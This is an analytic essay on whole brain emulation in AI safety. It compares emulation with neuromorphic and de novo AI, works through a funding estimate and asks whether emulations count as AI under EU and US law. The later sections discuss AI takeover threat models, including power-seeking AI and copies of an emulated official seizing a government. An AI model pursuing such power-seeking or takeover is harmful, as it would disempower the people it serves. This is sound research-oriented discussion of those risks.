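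The programme makes emulation, the safest outcome, possible, but it raises the overall risk because it increases the chance of neuromorphic AI even more. Given these risks, it would lower the overall risk only if it added more than two percentage points to the chance of emulation for every point it added to the chance of neuromorphic AI.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a more reassuring view from Koene and Sandberg, who concluded that emulation research might not help AI research very much. Their conclusion fits the idea that builders can copy a brain without understanding its algorithms, and is most convincing for connectome research.

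Eth hopes to favour emulation over neuromorphic AI by developing nanoscale probes that could record activity inside the synapses of a living brain. An emulation needs such details about a particular brain, whereas neuromorphic AI might need only general principles. The probes would also help neuromorphic AI compete with de novo AI. Eth thinks this matters less because he expects emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together, so a small advantage could more easily change which of them comes first.

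That assumption now looks doubtful, because de novo AI is so far ahead. For the same reason, spillover from a modest emulation programme is less worrying, since it would probably bring AGI forward by very little. The exception would be a major discovery about how brains learn, which AI developers could probably use. An emulation project couldn't avoid the subject, because without that knowledge its emulation couldn't learn.

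### Whether people can be trusted with this much power

An exact copy of a person has that person's faults. Some people would force their religion or politics on everyone else if they could, and a perfect emulation of one of them would be very dangerous. Good behaviour in ordinary life is weak evidence of how someone would behave as an emulation, since hardly anyone has had the chance to outthink every rival or make thousands of copies of themselves. The seven billion people in Eth's example each had one body and thought at normal speed, which is part of why none of them took over.

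Eth expects the first emulated humans to be more ethical than average, because most people would rather see someone better than themselves uploaded than someone worse. He accepts that unethical people might also find a way to be uploaded. If emulations became cheap enough for Hanson's em economy, employers would choose the most profitable workers rather than the most ethical.

The choice would also be limited to people willing to have their brains destroyed. One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* expected such volunteers to be unusual and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers who attempt peaks that have killed most of their predecessors, and people who are already dying. A terminally ill volunteer needn't be a fanatic, but very few terminally ill people are both first-rate alignment researchers and fit to hold great power.

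A project could upload many people and have them restrain one another, as people do now. This would work only if no faction controlled most of the computers. Operators could also use the tests and saved states that Shulman describes, and give each emulation a narrow role. Salamon suggests that such methods could make an organisation of emulations more predictable than its members, though she adds that moral objections might rule them out. These methods would also give the operators enormous power over minds that couldn't leave or resist, so people would have to trust the operators as well as the emulations.

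*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than other AI. Developers can see much more of a language model's internal states than of a living person's, and they will have put far more work into designing and testing it. Researchers could record every neuron in an emulation too, but that wouldn't necessarily let them read its intentions. But people have far more experience judging human character than judging an AI's. That experience would be most useful while the emulation lived much as other people do, and less useful once it ran at high speed among copies of itself.

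Well-meaning emulations could also create new dangers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* suggests that their speed might help them find solutions to threats such as global warming and nuclear war. But if they lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson imagines, a few large bombs could destroy them all.

### Small errors in the copy

Eth thinks minor mistakes in an emulation might be tolerable, because the brain copes with small disturbances. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is much less optimistic. Some antidepressants change how people process emotions, and sleep deprivation badly impairs the formation of lasting memories. Changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. According to the memo, a person emulated with chemical errors of similar size might wake up "effectively drunk or insane".

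These claims are compatible. A person who takes antidepressants usually stays sane and recognisable, and many benefit. But a safety plan needs the emulation to keep the original person's judgement and loyalties as well as the ability to hold a conversation. A slight increase in recklessness might not matter in an accountant but matter a great deal in someone supervising an AI more intelligent than any human.

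Builders could make the problem worse by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the participants considered training a large AI model to predict neural activity instead of text. Thiergart worried that it might only simulate a brain, not emulate it, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. The result could still be powerful, but the more an emulation relies on this kind of training, the less reason there is to expect it to have human values.

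Another participant was more hopeful, because human minds usually go wrong in ways that people recognise, and because researchers could test whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as a living brain's.

Sandberg suggested a way to test emulation methods before anyone uses them on a real brain. Researchers would take an artificial neural network whose computation they already know, translate it into realistic model neurons and build it into imitation brain tissue. They would then simulate a scan of the tissue and check whether their software could recover the original network. The test would reveal errors in reconstruction, but not a biological process that its designers had left out.

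Enhancing an emulation would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since making someone much more intelligent is a bigger change than any of these drugs or mutations produces. A project that wanted the safety of a known human character would do better to leave its emulations unaltered and accept that they might be much less capable than the AI they were supervising.

### A second dangerous transition

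Emulation wouldn't remove the need to build de novo AI safely. According to Eth, Bostrom argues that de novo AI will eventually be more powerful than any emulation because the structure of the brain doesn't limit it. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive its arrival and then the arrival of de novo AI. If de novo AI comes first and goes well, a later emulation adds little risk, because something more powerful is already in charge.

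Eth replies that the first transition would be fairly safe and would make the second much safer. He expects emulated researchers to be faster and more capable than biological ones. They could also give an AI many more examples of human choices to learn from. He argues that if even they couldn't build a safe de novo AI, biological humans would have been less likely to succeed.

Whether emulation first is better depends on how large that improvement is. If a is the risk from the first transition, p is the risk of building de novo AI without emulations and q is the risk of building it with their help, emulation first is safer when:

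(1 − a)(1 − q) > 1 − p

For example, if p is 20% and a is 5%, emulated researchers would have to reduce the second risk to below about 16%. That is a modest goal for a large population working at a thousand times human speed, but a demanding one for a few expensive copies working at five times human speed, especially if other AI is improving in the meantime.

### Slow computers or fast researchers

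In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and which policies might make it safer. They conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the supporting technologies arrive. Unlike Eth, they don't rank emulation against the other routes.

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower then and its effects more gradual. They suggest, less firmly, that it might also be safer if technicians could scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, since more people would then be among the first emulations.

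Their view of slow processors conflicts with Salamon's hope for thousands of years of research. Slow emulations would give society time to adapt but add little safety research, while fast ones could do far more research but their arrival would be more disruptive. Emulations would be slow on current hardware, so the argument for a gradual arrival would apply, but they would not provide most of the promised research time.

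Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that the danger depends on computer security. If owners can protect their processors from theft, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the research and software would make it safer. If attackers can easily steal computing time, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make matters worse. They tentatively favour open research because they see some reason to think computers can be made secure. Someone who doubts this should be more cautious about publishing a working emulator than a map of a brain.

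### What early funding would buy

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to estimate the value of funding emulation now for the sake of safety. It assumes that AGI comes first and that emulation helps only if the world then agrees to a moratorium on further AI development. Researchers could use existing AGI to build emulations during the moratorium. Without it, other AI would keep improving and surpass emulations.

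The calculation assumes that building an emulation takes 12 months after AGI, and that spending $100 million beforehand would shorten this by 0.3 months, or about nine days. The money changes the outcome only if the moratorium collapses during those nine days, when the funded project would be finished but the unfunded one would not.

Let h be the chance of collapse in any month, T the time needed to build an emulation and Δ the time saved. The chance that a moratorium lasts for T months is e^(−hT), so the extra chance of finishing before it collapses is about:

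V = hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts 12 months on average:

V = Δ ÷ (e × T) = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

A much shorter moratorium would probably collapse before either project finished, and a much longer one would probably outlast both.

| Average length of a moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Extra chance of success from saving 0.3 months |
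|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 72% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

Because a moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable length, the memo uses 0.3% instead of 0.9%. It then assumes a 1% chance that emulations prove useful for safety and that the world agrees to a moratorium. If both happen, it assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying 0.3%, 1% and 10% gives a reduction in that risk of three in a million for $100 million.

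The figure of 0.3 months comes from a guess about how much of the field's early work would still matter after AGI. If AGI is ten years away, then by the memo's estimate the whole field would spend $600 million by then and save two months in total. An extra $100 million would be about 15% of the spending, so its share is 0.3 months. The result is nearly the same if AGI is three years away, because the field would save only half a month but the extra money would be half of all spending, which makes its share 0.25 months.

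This guess matters because the greatest possible gain, 0.9%, depends only on the fraction of the remaining time that funding saves, which here is a fortieth. The memo assumes that the slowest step, finding the update rules, needs AI close to AGI and that nobody can usefully do it in advance. Yet $100 million would pay for about a million of the necessary measurements. If researchers made the right measurements before AGI and so avoided one three-month round of growing neurons, the greatest possible gain would rise to about 10%. They might easily make the wrong measurements, since an AI would probably choose better experiments, but the possibility justifies an estimate of more than nine days saved.

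The timing of the moratorium also matters. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, human researchers would have to finish the emulation themselves, which might take decades. Early funding could then save years, and saving three years out of 30 would raise the chance of success by up to 4%. The assumption that the risk of collapse is constant could also be wrong. If a treaty came up for renewal on a fixed date, saving nine days would matter a great deal to a project due to finish that week, but hardly at all to one due six months later.

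The other two numbers are just as uncertain, and the result is proportional to each of them. A 10% chance of a useful moratorium would make the funding ten times as valuable. A critic who thinks emulated humans are no safer than other AI would put the value at zero, however early the emulations arrived. The memo also leaves out any benefits after the transition, such as emulations helping people reflect on what they want from the distant future.

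Small grants look better than large ones in this calculation. The memo estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months, $100 million twice that, and $1 billion only half a month. It says the $10 million might be worth spending.

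## Deciding whether an emulated human counts as AI

Eth counts emulation as one of three kinds of AGI, whereas Bostrom lists it as a route to superintelligence separate from artificial intelligence. They broadly agree on what an emulation is and how it would work, so they differ mostly over the word "AI". But how that word is defined affects which forecasts an emulated human would settle and which laws would apply to one.

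Suppose technicians scan the brain of Ruth, an accountant, destroying it in the process. They then run an accurate, unaltered emulation that remembers her life, can learn and does her old job. There are at least four ways to decide whether the emulated Ruth is an AI.

### Four tests

A substrate test classifies a mind by what it runs on. The emulated Ruth runs on a computer, so she is an AI. This is the easiest test to apply, since nobody has to judge her character or trace her history, but it gives odd results for people who are only partly biological. Chalmers accepts that it isn't obvious whether enhanced brains should count as AI, but for the sake of his argument he classes a mind with a brain implant as artificial. If an implant made a biological Ruth cleverer than anyone now alive, his rule would make her an AI even though she still had her biological body.

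Under an origin test, a mind is an AI if people designed or trained it, but not if they copied it from a person. By this test, the emulated Ruth is not an AI. Engineers built the computer and wrote the equations for her neurons, but her skill with tax law came from evolution, her upbringing and decades of practice.

Under a continuity test, a mind is human if it keeps a human's values, memories and identity. On her first day, the emulated Ruth has the original's values and memories, but philosophers dispute whether she is also the same person. Although her origin can't change, her result on this test could, if she drifted or someone edited her until little of the original Ruth remained.

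Under a capability test, a system counts as AI if it does mental work cheaply, quickly and in as many copies as customers want, as AI does in the economy. Whether an emulated human passes depends on the price. A fivefold speed-up on today's chips would cost $8,000 per hour of thought, and no firm would pay that for the emulated Ruth to prepare tax returns. At $20 an hour, a firm could run ten thousand copies of her, and biological accountants would lose work to her as they might to a language model.

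An ordinary emulated human therefore counts as an AI by substrate, but as a human by origin and, at least at first, by continuity. She becomes an AI by capability once she is cheap enough to run.

### How researchers use the word

Chalmers's argument that human-level AI is possible depends on counting emulations as AI. It has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will eventually be able to emulate this machine.
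3. If they do, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. He bases the first premise on biology, since the brain, like every other organ, appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws. The second follows if one can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. The third follows, he says, because an emulation would by definition behave approximately as a human does.

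Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block would reject the third premise because they think an emulation might have no mind or intelligence. Chalmers sets their objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. But his definition of AI specifies how intelligent a system must be without explaining what "artificial" means. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained after an early talk that he refused to define AI, and his published paper only partly answers that complaint. In *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, Fabiano suggests that the most debated premise concerns consciousness. Yet someone could accept that the emulated Ruth is conscious and intelligent and still deny that her intelligence is artificial.

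Chalmers doesn't apply a strict substrate test either. In reply to critics who think the brain does something no ordinary computer can do, he says that an AI needn't be a computational system. An artificial device that exploited any unusual physics the brain relies on would also count. When he discusses values, he uses origin to divide AI into "human-based" systems, which extend or emulate a person, and "non-human-based" ones, but he counts both as AI.

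The philosopher Bradford Saad has used "AI" both to include emulations and to exclude them, in the same year. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses emulations as one of two types of AI system that developers might wrong while trying to make them safe. In their survey, Caviola and Saad give brain simulations as an example of computer systems other than AI systems. Each usage suits its purpose. The paper is about what happens when developers try to align a mind they have built, and an emulation raises that problem as much as a language model does. For the survey, Caviola and Saad needed a category, "digital minds", that covered both AI systems and brain simulations.

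Forecasters also have difficulty deciding whether an emulated human counts as AI. Metaculus asks whether emulation will be the first route to "human-level digital intelligence", but it calls the result "First Human AI" in the question's title and refers to "other forms of strong AI" in the background text, which implies that emulations are one form. In a question about his bet with Hanson, Matthew Barnett avoids the problem by comparing emulations with "de novo AGI". Salamon, in a draft with Luke Muehlhauser, also used "digital intelligence" to avoid stretching "AI" to cover emulations.

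Definitions based on capability can leave open whether an emulated human is AI without anyone noticing. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on AI forecasting, describes human-level AI as AI that can do roughly everything a human can. This sets how capable the AI must be but doesn't help decide whether the emulated Ruth is AI. AI Impacts also distinguishes AI that matches a human at any cost from AI that does so for what a human would cost. If the emulated Ruth is AI, she would meet the first standard on the day she started work and the second only after computing became far cheaper.

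The expert surveys that AI Impacts describes use another milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition doesn't say whether emulated humans count as machines or as human workers. If they count as machines, cheap emulations could bring the milestone closer. If they count as human workers, other machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than the emulations too, which would delay the milestone.

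Researchers can usually be clearer by naming the property that matters. Someone comparing development routes can write "de novo AI", and someone estimating the effect on wages can include any software that does the work. Laws are harder to adapt because courts have to apply the words the legislature chose.

### The European Union's definition of an AI system

The AI Act, which regulates the development, sale and use of AI in the EU, applies only to what it defines as an "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements. The emulated Ruth easily meets most of them.

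| Phrase in the definition | What it requires | The emulated Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software | Meets it |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some ability to produce outputs that no person controls or exactly specifies | Meets it, since nobody dictates her answers |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because learning in use is optional | Meets it, as would a copy with fixed synapses |
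| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers encode or that observers can work out from behaviour | Probably meets it, though her developers didn't choose her goals |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | A capacity to infer that comes from AI techniques | Open to dispute |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Outputs such as these | Meets it with every tax return |
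| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Some possible effect on the world or on a virtual setting | Meets it |

The phrase about objectives is awkward to apply to the emulated Ruth. The Commission distinguishes a system's own objectives from its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider supplies it for. An ordinary AI office assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately and the purpose of helping one department. The definition doesn't require the two to match. The emulated Ruth's purpose might be to prepare tax returns, while her objectives include seeing her children and not being switched off.

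Inference is the main difficulty, and the Commission treats it as essential. It interprets inference as referring especially to how developers build the system, and names two families of technique: machine learning, which learns from data how to achieve an objective, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded. If Ruth's builders only measured her synapses and put the values into equations, they used neither. Her lawyer could argue that she is a copy of something that learned, and that nobody used AI techniques to build her.

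The arguments that the act covers Ruth seem stronger. The act's explanatory text introduces the two families with the word "include", so the list may not be complete. It also mentions deriving models from data, and a brain scan is data. The act does exclude software that runs entirely on rules written by people, but people wrote only the equations for Ruth's neurons, not the wiring that makes her an accountant. Real builders would probably also use machine learning to estimate properties that the scan missed. The argument that a copy falls outside the act would be strongest for one made purely by measurement and very weak for one with many trained parts.

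The Commission treats biological or organic systems that provide computational capacity as machines, so moving Ruth onto a computer made of living cells wouldn't necessarily keep her from counting as AI.

An emulated human would therefore probably be an AI system under EU law, and whoever supplied her services could be placing a product on the market. The definition doesn't exempt systems that were once people. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively, and judges might hesitate to classify someone as a product if she remembers her childhood.

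### American laws that deny personhood to AI

According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine American state legislatures have considered or passed laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other government bodies with rule-making or judicial powers from granting or recognising legal personhood in things including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The chapter defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* but doesn't define artificial intelligence.

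The emulated Ruth would have trouble under this law whether or not a court classified her as an AI. If she is an AI, the first item on the list covers her. If she isn't, the state could argue that she is the computer that runs her, which is an inanimate object. She could reply that she is a human being, but she has no cells or DNA, and biologists assign only organisms to species. The final item, which covers members of any "taxonomic domain" other than human beings, probably wouldn't apply, since those domains classify living things. Even if no item covered her, she would still need some other law that made her a person.

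Utah's ban would deny Ruth both the rights of an individual and those of other legal persons, such as companies. The firm that owned her hardware could sign contracts and sue, but she could do neither in her own name. Although she would remember buying the original Ruth's house, she couldn't inherit it.

The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), a lawsuit by an organisation that seeks legal rights for animals, calls the Utah law vague and unconstitutional. An emulated human would illustrate the vagueness well, since her status could depend on a term the legislature left undefined.

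Other states' bills have similar gaps. In Tennessee, SB 837 would exclude AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). It passed the Senate 26–6 and the House 93–2, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) also reports that it passed the legislature. Sources conflict on whether it became law. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.

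Pody, a supporter of the Tennessee bill, described it as drawing a line between "man-made systems" and "God-created life" (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*). This is close to an origin test, but it doesn't settle Ruth's case, because she is a man-made copy of a life that Pody would consider God-created. The same announcement says that neither AI systems nor "machines" may be legal persons, so Ruth could be denied personhood as a machine even if she didn't count as an AI system.

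Legislators were thinking about chatbots. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Oklahoma lawmaker Cody Maynard compared AI to a hammer and mentioned people who try to marry AI companions. An Ohio bill, covered in Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*, would declare AI systems "nonsentient". If a court treated emulations as AI, a law like that would deny that the emulated Ruth could feel anything, regardless of what scientists had found.

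Laws unrelated to AI also define humans biologically. The law review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho's abortion statute defines an unborn child as an "individual organism of the species Homo sapiens". An emulation isn't an organism, and existing definitions of a human being were written for beings with bodies, so a legislature that wanted to protect emulated humans would probably have to mention them explicitly.

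### What survival and consciousness can settle

Ruth's family might find these legal arguments irrelevant. They would say that if the emulation is Ruth, then of course she is human. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides this claim into two questions: whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person.

On consciousness, Chalmers starts from gradual replacement, as Moravec did, and supposes that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, could make the difference between full experience and none. If it faded gradually, someone with badly reduced experience would sincerely report that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout. In his view, it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not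 on what they are made of. Jaeger disputes the argument's assumption that the replacements are perfect.

Chalmers is less sure about identity, because two good arguments reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a scan leaves the original unharmed, so there are two Daves, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave seems to be the real one, with Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave in that case, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain would turn DigiDave into Dave.

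In the opposing argument, which applies Moravec's reasoning, 1% of Dave's brain is replaced each month for 100 months. If he survives that, shortening the process from years to hours and then to seconds makes it almost the same as destructive uploading.

Chalmers leans towards the view that a person would survive uploading, but he would hesitate before having his own brain destroyed. He thinks the best reply to the first argument is that Dave might survive as both successors, as a person might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into different bodies. He thinks the best reply to the second is that preserving a person's identity may require the intermediate stages, which instant copying skips.

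Philosophers' answers depend heavily on their theory of what makes someone the same person over time. The 2009 survey that Shulman cited included a question about whether a person survives when a machine destroys their body and rebuilds it elsewhere. In Chalmers's breakdown of the answers, 67% of those who based identity on psychological continuity thought the person survived and 22% thought they died. Among those who based it on biology, 12% thought the person survived and 70% thought they died. Uploading is a harder case because it also changes the material.

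Answering both questions wouldn't settle whether the emulated Ruth is an AI. Consciousness doesn't separate humans from AI, because AI systems might be conscious too. In Caviola and Saad's survey, experts gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience, and 70% that machine-learning systems could.

Whether an emulation is the same person as the original doesn't settle whether it is human or AI either. Chalmers points out that an identical twin, even a perfect molecular duplicate, is a different person from the original. Such a twin would still be human. If the emulated Ruth is a new person with Ruth's character, the continuity test might reasonably count her as human based on her values and memories alone. If she is the original Ruth, the substrate test implies that Ruth has become an AI. Chalmers takes seriously the idea that a person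 could survive uploading, and he still classes emulations as AI.

Making the label depend on identity could also produce absurd results. On one theory that Chalmers discusses, a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. BioDave is therefore Dave while he lives, but DigiDave might become Dave when BioDave dies. If being Dave prevented DigiDave from being an AI, he would stop being one when BioDave died, even though his software had not changed.

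### Cases between a human and an AI

Builders could make many systems that resemble a person without being an accurate copy of one. The four tests separate them at different points.

| System | Substrate | Origin | Continuity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate emulation of Ruth | AI | Human | Human at first | AI once cheap |
| Heavily edited emulation of Ruth | AI | Human, then increasingly designed | Depends on the edits | AI if cheap enough |
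| Small network trained to imitate Ruth's emulation | AI | AI | Uncertain | AI, probably much sooner |
| Brain model built from many people's scans | AI | Mixed | No individual to continue | AI once cheap |
| Language model trained on Ruth's writing | AI | AI | Style and some opinions | AI if it can do the work |

Classifying by substrate puts every row in the same category, so it can't distinguish them. Classifying by capability separates them by price and skill, so two systems with nothing in common internally could fall in the same category.

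"Copied from a human" is too loose a statement of the origin test, because a language model trained on Ruth's emails also gets its content from a person. The distinction between emulation and simulation helps here, because the language model learns to reproduce only the brain's output. If the origin test requires a copy of the brain's inner workings, the language model is an AI however well it imitates Ruth.

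By the same rule, the distilled network is an AI, even though it was trained on data from a faithful emulation of Ruth. It might give the same answers as the emulation in almost every conversation. But Chalmers's argument for consciousness wouldn't apply to it, because its parts don't correspond to the parts of her brain. The original Ruth would therefore have good reason to ask which of the two she was paying for, even if her husband might not notice the difference.

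One of Chalmers's cases is hard to classify under this rule. He imagines a superintelligent AI reconstructing a dead person from writings, videos, genetic material, medical scans and other people's memories. With enough records, and knowledge of how human brains must be organised, it might produce something close to a working duplicate of the brain. Because the AI would have inferred the brain's inner workings instead of scanning them, the result looks like a trained system in how it was made but like a copy in its structure. For a system like this, it makes more sense to ask how closely its workings match the original's than how the builders obtained them, though nobody could check the match if the original brain had been destroyed.

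Bradley and Saad imagine a company that scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and builds an emulation called Emma. Many of her settings start as averages across all the volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. At first she can hardly be said to have beliefs. She reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis only after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, during which engineers adjust her by trial and error. Coherent thought takes about another million years. The company then spends some 10 million subjective years testing her and changing her goals before it lets customers use her.

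Bradley and Saad call Emma a whole brain emulation but say that uploading an individual would still be far beyond the company's abilities. She isn't an emulation under the definition that requires a particular brain. Eth would put a model of a generic brain between emulation and neuromorphic AI. Emma's origin is partly human, but the human part may be small. If there were 5,000 volunteers with an average age of 40, they would have 200,000 years of experience in total, a small fraction of what Emma went through in the laboratory. Although her general design comes from people, her goals come mostly from the company, so someone who trusts emulations because they inherit a human's values has little reason to trust her.

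Heavy editing can have a similar result. Suppose Ruth's operators make 100 changes, each replacing a random 1% of her preferences. Each change leaves 99% of her preferences as they were just before it, and her friends would still recognise her. After all 100, only about 37% of her original preferences would remain (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete change of mental architecture if it happened gradually, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. On that view, the final mind is still Ruth, even though most of her original preferences have been replaced.

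Anyone using the continuity test therefore has to specify whether it measures continuity of identity or of resemblance. An emulated human can remain the same person through many small changes while resembling her original self less and less. A family deciding whether to keep visiting her might care most about identity, but a government deciding whether to let her run a power grid should care about her present values, which neither her origin nor her identity guarantees. Using continuity to exclude emulated humans from the category of AI would require retesting them after every major edit and deciding in advance how much change is too much.

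## Applying the classification to definitions of AI takeover

Suppose an emulated defence minister makes ten thousand copies of himself, and the copies overthrow the government. Some people would call this an AI takeover because software now runs the country, while others would call it a coup because the new rulers are copies of a politician. Anyone who had forecast the chance of an AI takeover would need to know whether this counts as one, and most definitions of the term don't make that clear.

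An AI takeover is, roughly, an outcome in which AI takes decisive control of the world from humans. In this definition, an emulated human could count as AI, human, both or neither.

### Existing definitions

In its broadest use, "AI takeover" covers any future in which autonomous AI systems become able to override human decisions. This might happen suddenly, in a revolt, or gradually, as machines come to dominate the economy. This wording leaves open whether emulated humans are included.

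Bostrom worries about a superintelligent machine that seeks power as a means to some other goal. Controlling the world would give it more resources and stop anyone from interfering. The philosopher Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points out that Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence don't specify whether the mind runs on a computer or in living tissue, so a fast enough emulated human would qualify. But Bostrom also lists emulation separately from artificial intelligence, so in his terms a takeover by a superintelligent emulation need not be an AI takeover, whereas it would be for Eth, who classes emulations as AGI.

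Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the danger in six premises about what could happen by 2070:

1. People become able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could do with power over humans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
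4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% in May 2022.

None of the six premises mentions emulations. An emulated general who ran at a hundred times human speed could fit the first premise's description, because Carlsmith models planning on what people do when they organise a trip or design part of a machine. But he also writes of "non-human agents". In a footnote, he classes nations, companies and other bodies made up mainly of human agents as human, though not therefore harmless. Under that rule, a ministry staffed by emulated humans would count as human only if emulated humans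 do, which is the point in dispute.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses "takeover-seeking" for AIs that are actively trying to take over the world. Emulated workers who grew rich because they were cheaper than everyone else wouldn't fit that term, even if they ended up owning nearly everything.

In *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, Clarke and Martin define a takeover as AI systems making the most consequential decisions about the future and having goals that "aren't desirable by human standards". The definition leaves open whether an emulation is an AI system. If it is, whether rule by the defence minister's copies counts as an AI takeover depends on his character. It would count as soon as they had control if he were cruel, but not if he were decent, however long they ruled.

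*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses a broader term, "human disempowerment", to mean that humans lose their present autonomy and dominance "in relation to other beings and the environment". The other beings needn't be AI, so the term covers rule by emulated humans, provided they don't count as human themselves. The paper lists four routes by which AI might disempower people: misaligned goals, failures of cooperation, abuse of human trust, and retaliation by conscious AI. Emulated humans might also retaliate, for example if their owners made them work without pay and deleted them every evening.

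### One explicit answer

Hardly anyone seems to have directly addressed whether a takeover by emulated humans would count as an AI takeover. The clearest answer came in an online exchange between Carlsmith and Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who has a bet with Hanson about emulation.

Barnett described a future in which AIs have legal rights and gradually and lawfully acquire most of the wealth, political power and social status. Most of these AIs have strange goals, but people accept them as persons, and humans continue to live well. Many humans also upload themselves, expand their minds and stop calling themselves human. Barnett asked whether this would be an AI takeover, and whether it would be a bad one.

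Carlsmith replied that an AI takeover is any scenario in which AIs that "aren't directly descended from human minds" end up with most of the power or resources. He gave brain emulations as an example of what this definition excludes. So to judge Barnett's story, he wanted to know how much power the uploaded humans had. If the other AIs held most of the power, he would call the outcome a takeover, even though it was lawful and humans were thriving.

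He called a takeover bad if the AIs gained power by seriously violating norms of cooperation, for example through violence or crime, or if the resulting future had very little value. So Barnett's scenario might be a takeover but not a bad one.

Carlsmith also referred to emulated humans as AIs of human descent. He was apparently willing to call them AI and still exclude them from AI takeover, so classifying emulated humans as AI doesn't settle whether a world they control counts as an AI takeover. But he presented his definitions as a first attempt and gave no argument for leaving emulations out. A single exchange is also weak evidence of how other researchers use the term.

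### Why emulated humans might count

Emulated humans would share the speed and ease of copying that make advanced AI hard to control. Scientific American argues that biological humans probably couldn't keep up even if only one person uploaded. Carlsmith similarly warns about building agents much more intelligent than ourselves, and adds that the warning would apply to new biological agents too, human or not. On this view, much of the danger comes from the difference in ability, whether the more capable agents are biological or digital.

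The result could also be the same for the people who lose power, whether or not their new rulers were once human. In Hanson's em economy, some biological humans live on income from their investments while emulations do nearly all the work. Scientific American argues that this is too optimistic, because minds that clever should be able to work out how to take the investment income too. Biological humans would then need charity from the emulations to survive.

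Carboncopies, by contrast, is almost 100% certain that a whole brain emulation won't take over or destroy the world. It argues that an emulation would copy a human brain, so an emulated criminal would need as long as any other criminal to do serious harm. This is reassuring about one emulation running at human speed, but it doesn't apply to ten thousand copies of a minister who already knows how the army works, or to one emulation running so fast that its opponents have no time to respond.

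Human values might not protect biological humans either. Suppose a government of emulated humans sincerely wants as many happy lives as possible, and a digital person needs much less energy and land than a biological one. The government could support more happy lives by giving resources to digital people, and it might let the biological population shrink for reasons that many humans would recognise as moral. De novo AI with the same aim could make the same decision.

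On current hardware, this argument supports the opposite conclusion, because running an emulation takes far more power than keeping a person alive. The argument requires computing to become enormously more efficient, and it assumes that the government cares only about total welfare. Emulated humans who kept their promises, or who still loved their biological relatives, might protect biological humans even if doing so lowered total welfare.

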